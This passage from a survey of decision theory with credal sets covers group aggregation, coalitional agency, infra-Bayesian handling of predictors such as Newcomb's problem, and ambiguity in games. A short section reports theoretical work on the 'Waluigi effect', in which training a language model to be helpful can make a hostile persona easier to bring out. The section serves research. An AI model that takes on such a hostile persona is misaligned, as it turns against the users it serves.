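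Kurata and Nakamura's other main result shows how much the shared utility function matters. In their example, two politicians both give an event a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform gives the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it does not, and gives the second −70 and 30. The first expects to gain 10 if the probability is 0.8, and the second expects to gain 10 if it is 0.2, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform. Yet their average utility from the reform is −20 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group can respect all such shared doubts only by ignoring some people's tastes, unless everyone with positive weight has the same single distribution. When members share a credal set with more than one distribution, one member's tastes must prevail. Two people with the same imprecise beliefs are therefore not equivalent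 to one agent with those beliefs.

A group also differs from a credal set because adding a second person with the same opinion can change the result of a majority vote, while listing the same distribution twice does not change the set. The agent conditions all the distributions on the same evidence, so one distribution gives the agent no reason to revise another. People, however, can learn from disagreement. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill as $43 and $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, many philosophers think that each should become less confident on hearing the other's answer. People may also have private information that they can share or withhold.

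People also have reasons to misreport their beliefs. The epidemiologist who thinks that polio has a 20% chance of eradication can lower the linear pool from 50% to 43% by reporting 0%, and the same report reduces the logarithmic pool to 0. In a group that follows maximin, a member can block a project by exaggerating its worst case. Members who want different things can also bargain, for example by giving way on one decision in return for support on another. These incentives don't arise within a credal set, because probability distributions have no stake in what the agent does.

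The mathematics of group choice can still be useful for a single agent. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) treats choosing with one forecaster's credal set as a problem of combining several utilities, though it acknowledges that this is an unintuitive way to describe one person. The description is more literal in theories of coalitional agency, which model one agent as several subagents with their own goals. Among subagents, as among people, a unanimous preference deserves respect partly because overriding it would leave every member worse off by its own standards. An agent with a credal set should instead respect a preference shared by all its distributions because any of them might be the right one to act on.

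## How do credal sets compare with models of an agent as interacting parts?

Some theories treat an agent as several parts that compete or bargain. The simplest version has two parts, and the maximin rule has that form.

### A game against nature

Under maximin expected utility, the agent picks an option, and then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the distribution in the credal set that gives this option the lowest expected utility. This is a *zero-sum* game, in which nature gains whatever the agent loses.

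In the earlier bent coin example, p is between 0.3 and 0.7, A pays 10 on heads, B pays 10 on tails, and C pays a sure 4.5. If the agent moves first, nature can hold the expected payoff of either A or B to 3, so the agent takes C. If nature had to move first, it would choose p = 0.5, and the agent's expected payoff from either A or B would be 5, which is 0.5 more than the agent gets by moving first.

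This advantage disappears if the agent can toss a coin whose result nature does not see. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, with finitely many options and a closed, convex credal set,

max over mixtures f of min over p of E_p(f) = min over p of max over options f of E_p(f).

Both sides equal 5 here. The agent achieves the left side by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B, and nature achieves the right side by choosing p = 0.5. The theorem requires the set of probabilities to be convex. If p could only be 0.3 or 0.7, the left side would still be 5 but the right side would be 7.

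Nature is an opponent only in the formula, because nobody in the example profits when the agent loses. This second player represents the agent's own caution, so it is part of the agent rather than the world.

### Optimism and Pessimism

If one player can stand for caution, another can stand for hope. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, model an agent whose beliefs come from a game between two forces, Optimism and Pessimism. The agent has a collection 𝒫 of credal sets. Optimism picks a set P from the collection, and Pessimism then picks a distribution from P. The value of an option is its *dual-self expected utility*:

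W(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of min over p in P of E_p(f).

The rule reduces to maximin when the collection contains only one set, because Optimism then has no choice to make, and to maximax when every set contains only one distribution, because Pessimism then has none. The bent coin example falls between these two cases.

| Ranges for p that Optimism can pick | Value of A | Value of B | Fair toss between A and B |
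|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.6, or 0.4 to 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.4, or 0.6 to 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The agent welcomes the toss as a hedge in the first two rows but prefers the unknown odds in the third. This depends on how much the sets overlap. Pessimism can use any p from 0.4 to 0.6 in the second row whatever Optimism does, but no value of p is always available to it in the third.

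Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that an agent has preferences of this form exactly when it satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maximin except uncertainty aversion. The class includes Choquet expected utility and the Hurwicz rule. It also allows one person to avoid unknown odds in some bets and seek them in others.

For example, with the ten-colour urn of unknown mix, most people prefer a known 50% chance to a bet on any five colours, but many prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 10% chance. Suppose someone's credal set contains every distribution that gives each colour a probability of at least 0.05, and they follow the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 0.7 on the worst case. One colour has a probability between 0.05 and 0.55, so the bet on it is worth 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.2, more than the known 10% chance. Five colours together have a probability between 0.25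 and 0.75, so the bet on them is worth 0.4, less than the known 50% chance.

This person turns down a hedge among ten equally good bets, because picking one of the ten colours at random would give a known 10% chance of winning. They accept a hedge between two, because tossing a coin to choose between five colours and the other five gives a known 50% chance. In general, a dual-self agent accepts every hedge that removes all uncertainty from k equally good options exactly when any k sets in its collection share a distribution. Under the Hurwicz rule, this holds for every credal set if the weight on the worst case is at least 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.9 for ten.

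The Hurwicz rule cannot represent someone whose attitude depends on the subject of the bet. A survey of investors that Chandrasekher and colleagues cite found that some avoid unknown odds about foreign stocks but seek them about domestic ones, although others showed the reverse and the average difference was small. Two credal sets are enough to model such an investor:

- In one set, the domestic market rises with a probability between 0.55 and 0.6.
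- In the other, it rises with a probability between 0.4 and 0.45.
- In both sets, the foreign market rises with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Optimism can pick whichever set favours a given domestic bet, so bets on a rise and on a fall are each worth 0.55, and the investor prefers either one to a bet on a fair coin. The choice of set makes no difference to foreign bets, which are worth 0.4 in either direction.

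These choices do not show that the investor has two selves, because the same preferences can come from a game in which Pessimism moves first, though perhaps with a different collection of sets, or from a single self that decides how cautious to be about each option. The choices do determine one credal set of relevant distributions. Option f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every distribution in this set exactly when the agent ranks f at least as high as g and keeps that ranking when both are mixed in the same proportions with any other option. The part of the agent's preferences that satisfies independence therefore follows Bewley's unanimity rule. Learning requires no new rule either, since the agent updates each set in the collection prior by prior.

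Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, replace the game with a veto for each self. Their agent prefers f to g only if f's lower and upper expectations are both higher than g's. It prefers A, whose expectation ranges from 3 to 7, to a sure 2.5, but it cannot rank A against C. It can rank more pairs than Bewley's agent. For example, both selves prefer A to a ticket that pays 9 on tails, whose expectation ranges from 2.7 to 6.3. Bewley's agent would leave these two unranked because the ticket is better than A if p is below about 0.47.

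### Coalitional agency

Optimism and Pessimism only push one agent's expected utility up or down, so they have no interests of their own. By contrast, Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, set out a theory in 2025 called *coalitional agency*, in which an agent consists of subagents with their own beliefs and goals. These subagents cooperate and compete, and each consists of smaller subagents in turn. Ngo wants a theory that applies equally to a person's drives, a person, a company and a country. The idea that a mind is a society goes back at least to Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*.

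The standard way to combine expected-utility maximisers is to build another one, which by Harsanyi's theorem must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo objects that this leaves too few possibilities. Suppose Cara and Dan each care only about how much cake they get, and value every slice equally. The merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has more weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could make it take everything from one of them. Cara and Dan might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a toss to both of its possible results. Whoever gets no cake would also have a reason to back out of the merger.

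A credal set does not solve this problem, because a maximin agent values a coin toss only as a hedge against unknown odds. Cara and Dan know who will get the cake under each option, so their reason for tossing a coin is fairness, not uncertainty. An agent that tosses a coin for fairness violates independence even among lotteries with known chances, where a maximin agent satisfies it.

Critics replied that the cake example is too simple. If Cara and Dan value every slice equally, both should be happy for all the cake to go to whoever turns out to be cheaper to bake for, since each then expects more cake than from an even split of the budget. If they value each extra slice less than the last, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities already leads to sharing. Ngo accepted this but answered that such a deal rewards lying about costs, and that whoever learns they will get nothing has a reason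 to defect. The example is therefore better evidence that merging is hard to enforce than that the merged agent would have the wrong preferences.

Another critic argued that merging agents would reject any deal if a different one was better for both, and that the remaining deals produce expected-utility maximisers, sometimes after an initial coin toss. The argument holds if the parties agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, each would rather have more influence in the futures it considers likely. In Andrew Critch's model of such a merger, the merged agent multiplies the weight on each party's goals by the probability that party gave to what has happened. If Cara and Dan start with equal weights, and Cara gave rain a probability of 0.8 while Dan gave it 0.2, then after rain Cara's goals count four times as much as Dan's. This reweighting changes what the agent wants, unlike Halpern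 and Leung's, which applies the same arithmetic to the distributions in a credal set and changes only what the agent believes.

Instead of a utility function, Ngo proposes that subagents should agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. A familiar example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. For a whole mind, he suggests three mechanisms:

- *Prediction markets* for beliefs, in which subagents profit by correcting prices that they think are wrong.
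- *Auctions* for plans, in which a subagent bids for the right to carry out its plan and collect the reward, so it has no reason to bid more than it expects the plan to earn.
- *Votes* on values, perhaps by drawing one ballot at random, which encourages subagents to agree on compromises beforehand but also rewards those that start from extreme positions.

The market gives each claim a single price, and Ngo treats these prices as the coalition's beliefs. The members' disagreement does not appear in those beliefs, so the coalition is closer to a pool of opinions than to a credal set. Ngo also argues that subagents may think in different terms. One may produce an elaborate plan that another cannot fault in detail but recognises as the sort that usually fails. A credal set cannot represent this objection, since all its distributions assign probabilities to the same states.

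Ngo hypothesises that ideal bargaining among expected-utility maximisers would often lead to a procedure like this one. He calls the work vague and tentative, and nobody has proved the hypothesis.

### When do all the members gain?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turn part of this picture into mathematics. They represent an agent by a distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, which expresses its goals as well as its beliefs. A hungry agent, for example, gives high probability to outcomes in which it eats. Its utility from an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), a choice they base on the fact that developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. The composite agent P is the logarithmic pool of its members. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution:

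Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o) > 0.

With only two outcomes, two members that differ can never both gain. Let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to one of the outcomes, and let x be the pool's probability for it. The gain simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) · log( xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ) ).

A member therefore gains only if the pool gives that member's favourite outcome a higher probability than the member does. But x always lies between the two members' probabilities, so if they have the same favourite, the member who gives it the higher probability loses, and if they have different favourites, both lose. Suppose Cara gives probability 0.9 to getting the whole cake herself and 0.1 to Dan getting it, while Dan's probabilities are the reverse. The equally weighted pool gives each outcome 0.5, and each member's expected utility falls from −0.33 to −1.20.

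A third outcome makes room for compromise:

| | They share | Cara gets it all | Dan gets it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Dan | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the logarithmic pool, each member's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51. Each gives very little probability to the outcome that favours only the other, and multiplying the probabilities makes both of those outcomes unlikely. Lee and colleagues prove that groups in which every member gains this way exist for any number of members once there are at least three outcomes. Under the linear pool, each member's expected utility falls to −0.81. Lee and colleagues also prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Linear pooling works like drawing one member at random and using that member's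 distribution, which no other member can rate more highly than its owner does.

This measure of gain is questionable. By her own utility function, Cara would do best if sharing were certain, which would give her log 0.8, or −0.22. She could achieve that without Dan by putting all her probability on sharing. So some of the gain that the theory attributes to joining comes from becoming more decisive. The theory also adds up the members' utilities with fixed weights, the method Ngo criticises. The composite avoids giving all the cake to one member because it draws an outcome from its distribution instead of always choosing the best one.

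Other theorems show that any distribution that gives every outcome positive probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions, so being able to divide a system into subagents is no evidence that it contains them. For some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Even when a member gains from joining a group, one of its own parts can lose.

### Language models

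Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the rival of the video-game character Luigi, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. They prove that if training increases the weight on a helpful component, keeps the model's overall log-probabilities almost unchanged, and does not reduce the weight on other components that lean the same way, then some opposed component must gain weight. This result follows largely from the assumptions. If the overall log-probabilities must stay nearly fixed, added weight in one direction has to be offset by added weight in the other, but developers usually train a model because they want those probabilities to change.

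Another theorem supports bringing out the hostile persona before suppressing it. If bringing it out makes a new direction of change available, an equally small change to the model can remove more bad behaviour. The comparison does not count the change needed to bring the persona out. Lee and colleagues present these results as theory, not findings about any particular model, and call "Luigi" and "Waluigi" heuristic names.

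Ren, Lee and Kondor, in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, measured the gains in three trained language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They divided each model's components into groups and counted a division as feasible if no group lost by being part of the whole. Random divisions were often feasible in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. A search algorithm found a feasible division in all but one test condition. When they scrambled the models' parameters, both random and searched divisions were almost never feasible, so the measure detects something the models learned. Ren and colleagues leave open whether this is a structure of subagents or a more general kind of coherence.

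### Wholes and parts of the same type

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, asks for a theory of agents made of agents that would do for this subject what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. He sets three requirements:

- The whole and its parts must be mathematical objects of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
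- The theory must be able to describe real situations, such as conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- The objects must represent something like beliefs and goals.

Credal sets meet the first requirement for beliefs. A single distribution is a credal set with one member, and the rule of Crès and colleagues combines several experts' credal sets into another credal set, which could then be combined with others. Credal sets do worse on the second requirement. Suppose one department of a company puts the chance of a sale between 0.2 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. The smallest convex set that contains both ranges runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which is the same set a single department would have if it were unsure of the whole range. The combined set no longer shows that there were two departments or that they disagreed.

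Credal sets fail the third requirement, because their members share one utility function and have no goals of their own. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proposed sets of probability and utility pairs, which give members different goals. But Kulveit also wants parts and wholes to have goals about each other, as when a company wants more loyal employees. No pair in such a set can act on another. Logarithmic pools satisfy the first requirement, since a pool of distributions is itself a distribution. They can also show a whole gaining while one of its parts loses, but they do not describe how the parts would respond.

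A review of Kulveit's essay proposes a test for whether a group counts as one agent. A decision shows intent if it is the only best choice under some belief and some utility function. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each toss can show intent, because a player who expects the other to anticipate a fixed choice does best by being unpredictable. The pair's joint decision cannot show intent, because it is a lottery over four results with known chances, and no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers such a lottery to all of its results.

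Maximin explains the individual tosses more simply. Tossing a coin guarantees a half chance of winning to a player who knows nothing about the other's choice, while picking a side could leave the player with no chance. Maximin does not help explain the pair, because no unknown odds remain once both players are treated as one agent.

### Drawing a leader at random

One critic of coalitional agency argued that coalitions are unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. The coalition would then be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Ngo replied that a random leader is usually much worse than the best deal available. Suppose one subagent cares 90% about food and 10% about music, and another has the opposite priorities. Each gets 0.9 of what it wants if it controls what it cares about most, but expects only 0.5 if they pick a leader at random.

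The reply is right about this example, but not about Cara and Dan, who expect half the cake whether they split it or draw lots for it. Even in this example, an agent that maximised the equally weighted sum of the two utilities would also give each subagent 0.9, so subagents that want to avoid the losses from a random leader could still agree to become a single maximiser.

Ngo grants that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes become dictatorships, but adds that countries that stay free have tended to overtake those that do not. Another participant doubted that this would continue once AI can do most human work. Ngo also accepts that coalitions and ideal maximisers behave alike in the limit of perfect planning. But he thinks the coalitional description is better for any agent that cannot yet plan in the real world as precisely as a chess engine plans on the board, and he thinks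 this includes agents well beyond human ability.

The table compares the models.

| Model | What conflicts | Ranks every pair? | Independence | Learning | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over a credal set | Distributions | Yes | When mixing with constants | Updates each distribution | None |
| Unanimity over a credal set | Distributions | No | Always | Updates each distribution | None |
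| Dual-self expected utility | Optimism and Pessimism, over which distribution to use | Yes | When mixing with constants | Updates each distribution in each set | None; the rules of the game are fixed |
| Unanimity of two selves | Best-case and worst-case values | No | When mixing with constants | No rule proposed | None; either self can veto |
| Coalitional agency | Subagents' beliefs and goals | Depends on the procedure | Can fail even with known odds | Subagents trade on predictions | Subagents negotiate the procedure |
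| Logarithmic pool | Members' distributions over outcomes | Yes | Always | Members' distributions or weights change | None; the theory only checks who gains |

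## What changes when the environment predicts or responds to the agent?

In a maximin agent's game against nature, nature is only a way to describe the agent's caution. But some real environments contain something that reacts to the agent, such as a rival or a program that forecasts its behaviour. The examples so far mostly assumed that the agent's choice has no effect on the odds. A bent coin has the same chance of heads whichever side you bet on, but if someone predicted your bet before bending the coin, the chance of heads may depend on which side you chose.

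### Policy-dependence

A *policy* is a rule that tells an agent what to do after every possible history. An environment is *policy-dependent* if outcomes depend on what the agent would do, including in situations that never arise, as well as on what it does. On the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, gave the example of counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1 million, but only if you would have paid after heads.

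A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. An agent that updates on heads therefore refuses, even though it would have committed to paying before the toss if it could.

Even a precise agent can violate dynamic consistency when the environment predicts its choices. This could not happen with Ellsberg's urn, because the payoff on yellow was the same whether the agent planned to bet on red or black. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. Once the agent conditions on heads, it no longer counts the tails payoff that made paying worthwhile, so it refuses to pay even if it had planned to. *Updateless decision theory* avoids this reversal by choosing a whole policy in advance and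 following it. Someone who has just seen heads may still object to paying for a prize they can no longer win.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds 1 and an opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put 10 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right with probability a whichever you choose, the expected payoffs are

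- one box: 10a;
- both boxes: 1 + 10(1 − a) = 11 − 10a.

Taking one box and taking both are worth the same when the predictor's accuracy, a, is 0.55, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Above that, taking one box is worth more. At a = 0.9, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 2.

*Causal decision theory* calculates these values differently. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the probability q that it is full does not depend on what you do now. Taking one box is worth 10q and taking both is worth 10q + 1, so taking both is better. The two calculations differ in whether they use one distribution over the box's contents or a separate one for each choice. *Evidential decision theory*, which treats your choice as evidence about the prediction, uses separate distributions and takes one box. But Kosoy points out that it fails in counterfactual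 mugging, as causal decision theory does, because once you know that the coin landed heads, paying is not evidence that you will receive anything.

An agent may also be unsure how accurate the predictor is. Suppose it knows only that a is between 0.5 and 0.9. Taking one box is then worth at least 5 and taking both is worth at least 2, so a maximin agent takes one. Maximality permits either choice, because taking both is better if a is 0.5 and taking one is better if a is 0.9. In general, the worst case for taking one box is the lowest possible a and the worst case for taking both is the highest, so maximin favours one box exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 0.55.

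### Predictors in infra-Bayesianism

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give each policy its own credal set. *belief functions and decision theory* calls such a map a belief function, although it is not the kind that Dempster and Shafer developed. If Θ(π) is the credal set for policy π (in the full theory, a set of affine measures) and U is the agent's utility, the policy's value is

V(π) = min over p in Θ(π) of E_p(U),

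and the agent follows the policy with the highest value. In Newcomb's problem with a known accuracy, each credal set has one member, and the values are 10a and 11 − 10a.

So far, the hypothesis simply specifies the answer, and a precise agent with one distribution per policy would do just as well. The theory's more interesting result is that ordinary environments, which respond only to actions, can produce the same values. For example, one environment could be built for an agent that takes one box, with the opaque box full with probability a. Another could be built for an agent that takes both boxes, with the opaque box full with probability 1 − a. An agent gets an infinite reward, called *Nirvana*, if it acts differently from the agent the environment was built for.

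| Policy | Environment built for one box | Environment built for both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10a | infinite | 10a |
| Take both boxes | infinite | 11 − 10a | 11 − 10a |

The agent judges each policy by its worst environment, so the infinite rewards never count and the correct values remain. Without the added rule, the entries that are now infinite would be 10(1 − a) for taking one box and 10a + 1 for taking both. If a is above 0.5, taking both would then guarantee 1 more than taking one. Diffractor, who wrote up the theory with Kosoy, notes that the trick would also work for an agent that judged policies by their best case, but with an infinite punishment instead of a reward.

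*Belief functions and decision theory* proves that this construction works for any set of policy-dependent environments in which changing what the policy does in the far future has little effect now. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over the set. If the set contains only one environment, the agent does exactly what updateless decision theory recommends, even if the predictor makes mistakes. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy called the resulting behaviour more or less equivalent to functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory.

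The trick can fail when an agent cannot prove a prediction wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the larger one only if it expects the agent, on seeing that box full, to leave the smaller one behind. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, the larger box is empty. An agent that would have taken only the full box then never sees it full, so it cannot contradict the prediction and earn the infinite reward. Its worst case is the same as that of an agent that would take both, so it has no reason to leave the smaller box behind. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the larger box is sometimes full and the trick works again. To cover a perfect predictor, the theory has to give some infinite rewards a probability that is positive but smaller than any positive real number.

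Policies must also be deterministic, because an agent that tossed a private coin would sometimes contradict any definite prediction and would therefore expect an infinite reward. To randomize, the agent has to use a coin in the environment, which the predictor may be able to read. The analysis also assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis about the predictor, which is easier than learning it. Aryal and colleagues included a version of Newcomb's problem in the tests of their infra-Bayesian program.

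One reader objected that in Newcomb's problem this agent is just an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to wrong predictions. The reply accepted this. The two differ in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that evaluates whole policies pays and an evidential agent does not. In both problems, the agent succeeds because it evaluates policies, not because its beliefs are imprecise. Imprecision matters when the agent does not know how the predictor works.

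### The coin and the die

Dalrymple's July 2026 proposal for scoring distributions began with a case of this kind. A coin is biased by more than five percentage points, but you do not know exactly how much or in which direction. You can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die landing on 12 or higher, which has probability 0.45. If a predictor may have foreseen your bet and rigged the coin against it, the die seems a sensible choice.

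The die is not the best bet under any single distribution over the coin's result. If heads has probability h, the bets on heads and tails win with probabilities h and 1 − h, and the larger of these is at least 0.5. Adding more hypotheses about the coin does not change this, because averaging over them still gives some value of h. The die plays the same role as the sure 4.5 in the bent-coin example. If h could be anything from 0 to 1, maximin selects the die, maximality permits it and E-admissibility rejects it.

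Several commenters replied that the agent should use probabilities conditional on its own action. For example, it could be certain that the coin will land opposite to its bet. Betting on heads or tails then wins with probability 0, so betting on the die is best. One commenter added that an agent needs such probabilities anyway, because an agent that ignored its own actions when making predictions would not know that driving into a building is dangerous.

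Dalrymple accepted conditional distributions as beliefs but argued that they are families of distributions, one for each action, rather than single probability distributions. If you combine them into a joint distribution, the coin still has one overall probability of landing heads, and given that probability, one of the coin bets is better than the bet on the die. Dalrymple compared this to Judea Pearl's work on causation, which introduced special notation for actions because ordinary probabilities could not express their effects.

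The commenters are right that a precise agent can choose the die. A state can specify how the coin would land after each possible bet, and the agent can have a single distribution over such states. Suppose there is a probability q that the coin is rigged against the agent's bet, and that it is otherwise equally likely to favour either side. A bet on the coin then wins with probability (1 − q)/2, which is less than 0.45 if q is above 0.1. Only a causal decision theorist who treats the coin's result as already fixed must reject the die, for the same reason they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

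But the agent now needs a value for q and may have no grounds for choosing one. If q could be anything from 0 to some number above 0.1, a maximin agent chooses the die. The example is therefore a better argument for imprecision about whether someone is predicting you than for the claim that no probability distribution can handle prediction.

### Learners that cannot model each other

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty when two agents learn about each other. Alice and Bob repeatedly play a game whose rules they know. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes that it belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H, and if both players use such a strategy, each player's assumption about the other is false.

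For example, suppose they repeatedly play matching pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails and Alice wins if the choices match. Each assumes that the other is repeating a fixed cycle, such as heads, heads, tails, so each naturally watches until they can identify the cycle and then exploits it. But a player who does this is reacting to the other's moves rather than repeating a fixed cycle. They could add cycle-spotting strategies to H, but a strategy that learns to beat those may again lie outside H.

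The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a broad and natural class that contains its own learners. According to Kosoy and Pathak, it remains open. Some progress has come from *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the device.

On AXRP, Kosoy gave a general reason for the difficulty. An agent is too complex to appear among its own hypotheses, because it has to do calculations with all of them and so needs more computing power than any one of them describes. An agent also cannot fully predict something that predicts it, because it could then do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Kosoy therefore treats Newcomb's predictor as a special case of an environment that is not among the agent's hypotheses.

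A credal set lets Alice describe part of Bob's strategy without assuming anything about the rest. Suppose she discovers that Bob plays heads in every even-numbered round. She can play heads in those rounds and toss a coin in the others. If Bob cannot see the toss in advance, she wins three quarters of the rounds on average, whatever he does in the odd-numbered ones. Regret bounds for such hypotheses limit how far a learner who doesn't know the pattern at the start can fall short of a guarantee like this. H therefore doesn't need to include Bob's whole strategy, but this approach helps only if his play has a regularity that Alice can describe, and that regularity may not last if Bob is also learning.

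### Equilibrium with credal sets

Game theory usually assumes that players have already solved this problem. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies that the others actually use, so their beliefs about one another are exactly right. Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, relaxed this condition. Each player i has a strategy σᵢ and a credal set Bᵢ over what the others will do, and the following must hold:

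- σᵢ maximises the minimum of uᵢ(σᵢ, p) over all p in Bᵢ, where uᵢ is the player's expected utility;
- Bᵢ contains the distribution that the others' strategies actually produce.

If every Bᵢ has a single member, this is a Nash equilibrium. If every Bᵢ contains all distributions, each player maximises the lowest payoff they could get, whatever the others play.

The sets can include distributions in which other players' choices are correlated, even if nobody arranged this. Klibanoff imagines a player who knows that two others grew up with the same social norm, either always going left or always going right, but does not know which. Any mixture of these two possibilities makes the others' choices correlated, even though they choose separately.

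Such an equilibrium can differ from every Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice can go to a meeting, which is worth 4 to her if Bob comes and 0 if he does not, or stay at home, which is worth 3. Bob prefers to come whatever Alice does. In the only Nash equilibrium, both go. But if Alice thinks the probability that Bob will come is between 0.5 and 1, going has a minimum expected utility of 2, so she stays at home. This satisfies Klibanoff's definition because her credal set includes Bob's actual strategy, which is to come with probability 1.

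Lo's *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (1995) rules this out by requiring that everything Alice considers possible be a best response for Bob. Alice must then be certain that Bob will come, so she goes. Klibanoff also proposed a refinement based on common knowledge that the players are rational. Which condition is better depends on whether Alice is unsure only of what a rational Bob would do, or also of whether Bob is rational. Lo's condition is better for isolating the effect of unknown odds, because without it Alice's choice may reflect doubts about Bob's rationality.

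Some evidence suggests that people bring such caution to games. In four experiments that Klibanoff cites, between 40% and 65% of subjects showed some aversion to uncertainty about other players, though often only a little. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) reports work by Eichberger and Kelsey showing that the effect of this caution depends on how the players' actions combine. If one person's effort makes another's less necessary, fear that others will do little leads everyone to do more, which can leave them all better off. The same fear leads everyone to do less when each person's effort is worthwhile only if others contribute too. Later experiments by Kelsey and le Roux found opposite effects in the two kinds of game.

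Caution can also spread through a group. In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), players who use maximin and prior-by-prior updating receive private signals about the state of the world and choose between two actions, such as investing or not. Even if a player knows how everyone responds to each signal, they don't know the odds of the others' signals, so they don't know the odds of the others' actions either. Uncertainty about the state alone may settle the choice for only a tiny share of players, but the effect grows as others take account of what those players will do, and still others take account of them.

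### Creating unknown odds on purpose

Players can also make themselves harder to predict. In ordinary game theory they use mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with known probabilities. *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass 2013), a thesis that builds on work with Frank Riedel, also lets players draw from urns whose exact composition nobody knows, not even the player using them. A strategy is then a closed, convex set of mixed strategies. In an *Ellsberg equilibrium*, no player can raise their worst-case expected utility by switching to a different set.

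Such an urn can give an opponent a reason to randomise, as the bent coin did. It can also produce an outcome that cannot occur in any Nash equilibrium. Sass illustrates this with a game by Joseph Greenberg in which two small countries, A and B, each choose war or peace. If either chooses war, a superpower, C, punishes one of them without knowing which one started it. Each cell below gives the payoffs to A, B and C in that order.

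| What A and B choose | C punishes A | C punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses war | 0, 9, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Only B chooses war | 3, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |
| Both choose peace | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, B chooses war, A chooses war half the time, and C punishes each country with probability 1/2. The expected payoffs for A, B and C are 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. All three would need to behave differently for peace to last, but no ordinary mixed strategy for C makes peace a best response for both countries.

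- If B chooses peace, A gets 9(1 − P) from war and 4 from peace, so A chooses peace only if P is at least 5/9.
- If A chooses peace, B gets 9P from war and 4 from peace, so B chooses peace only if P is at most 4/9.

No value of P satisfies both conditions. But suppose C uses an urn for which P could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A's worst case is P = 0.6 and B's is P = 0.4, so each values war at 3.6 and prefers peace. C gets 4 whatever urn it uses, so it has no reason to change. Any range that extends below 4/9 and above 5/9 has the same effect.

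This equilibrium is fragile. C gains nothing directly from its urn, because some ordinary mixed strategy always does at least as well if the others' strategies stay the same. The urn helps C only because the countries fear it. If they instead treated P as 0.5, for example because they had learned from experience that C punishes both equally often, each would expect 4.5 from war.

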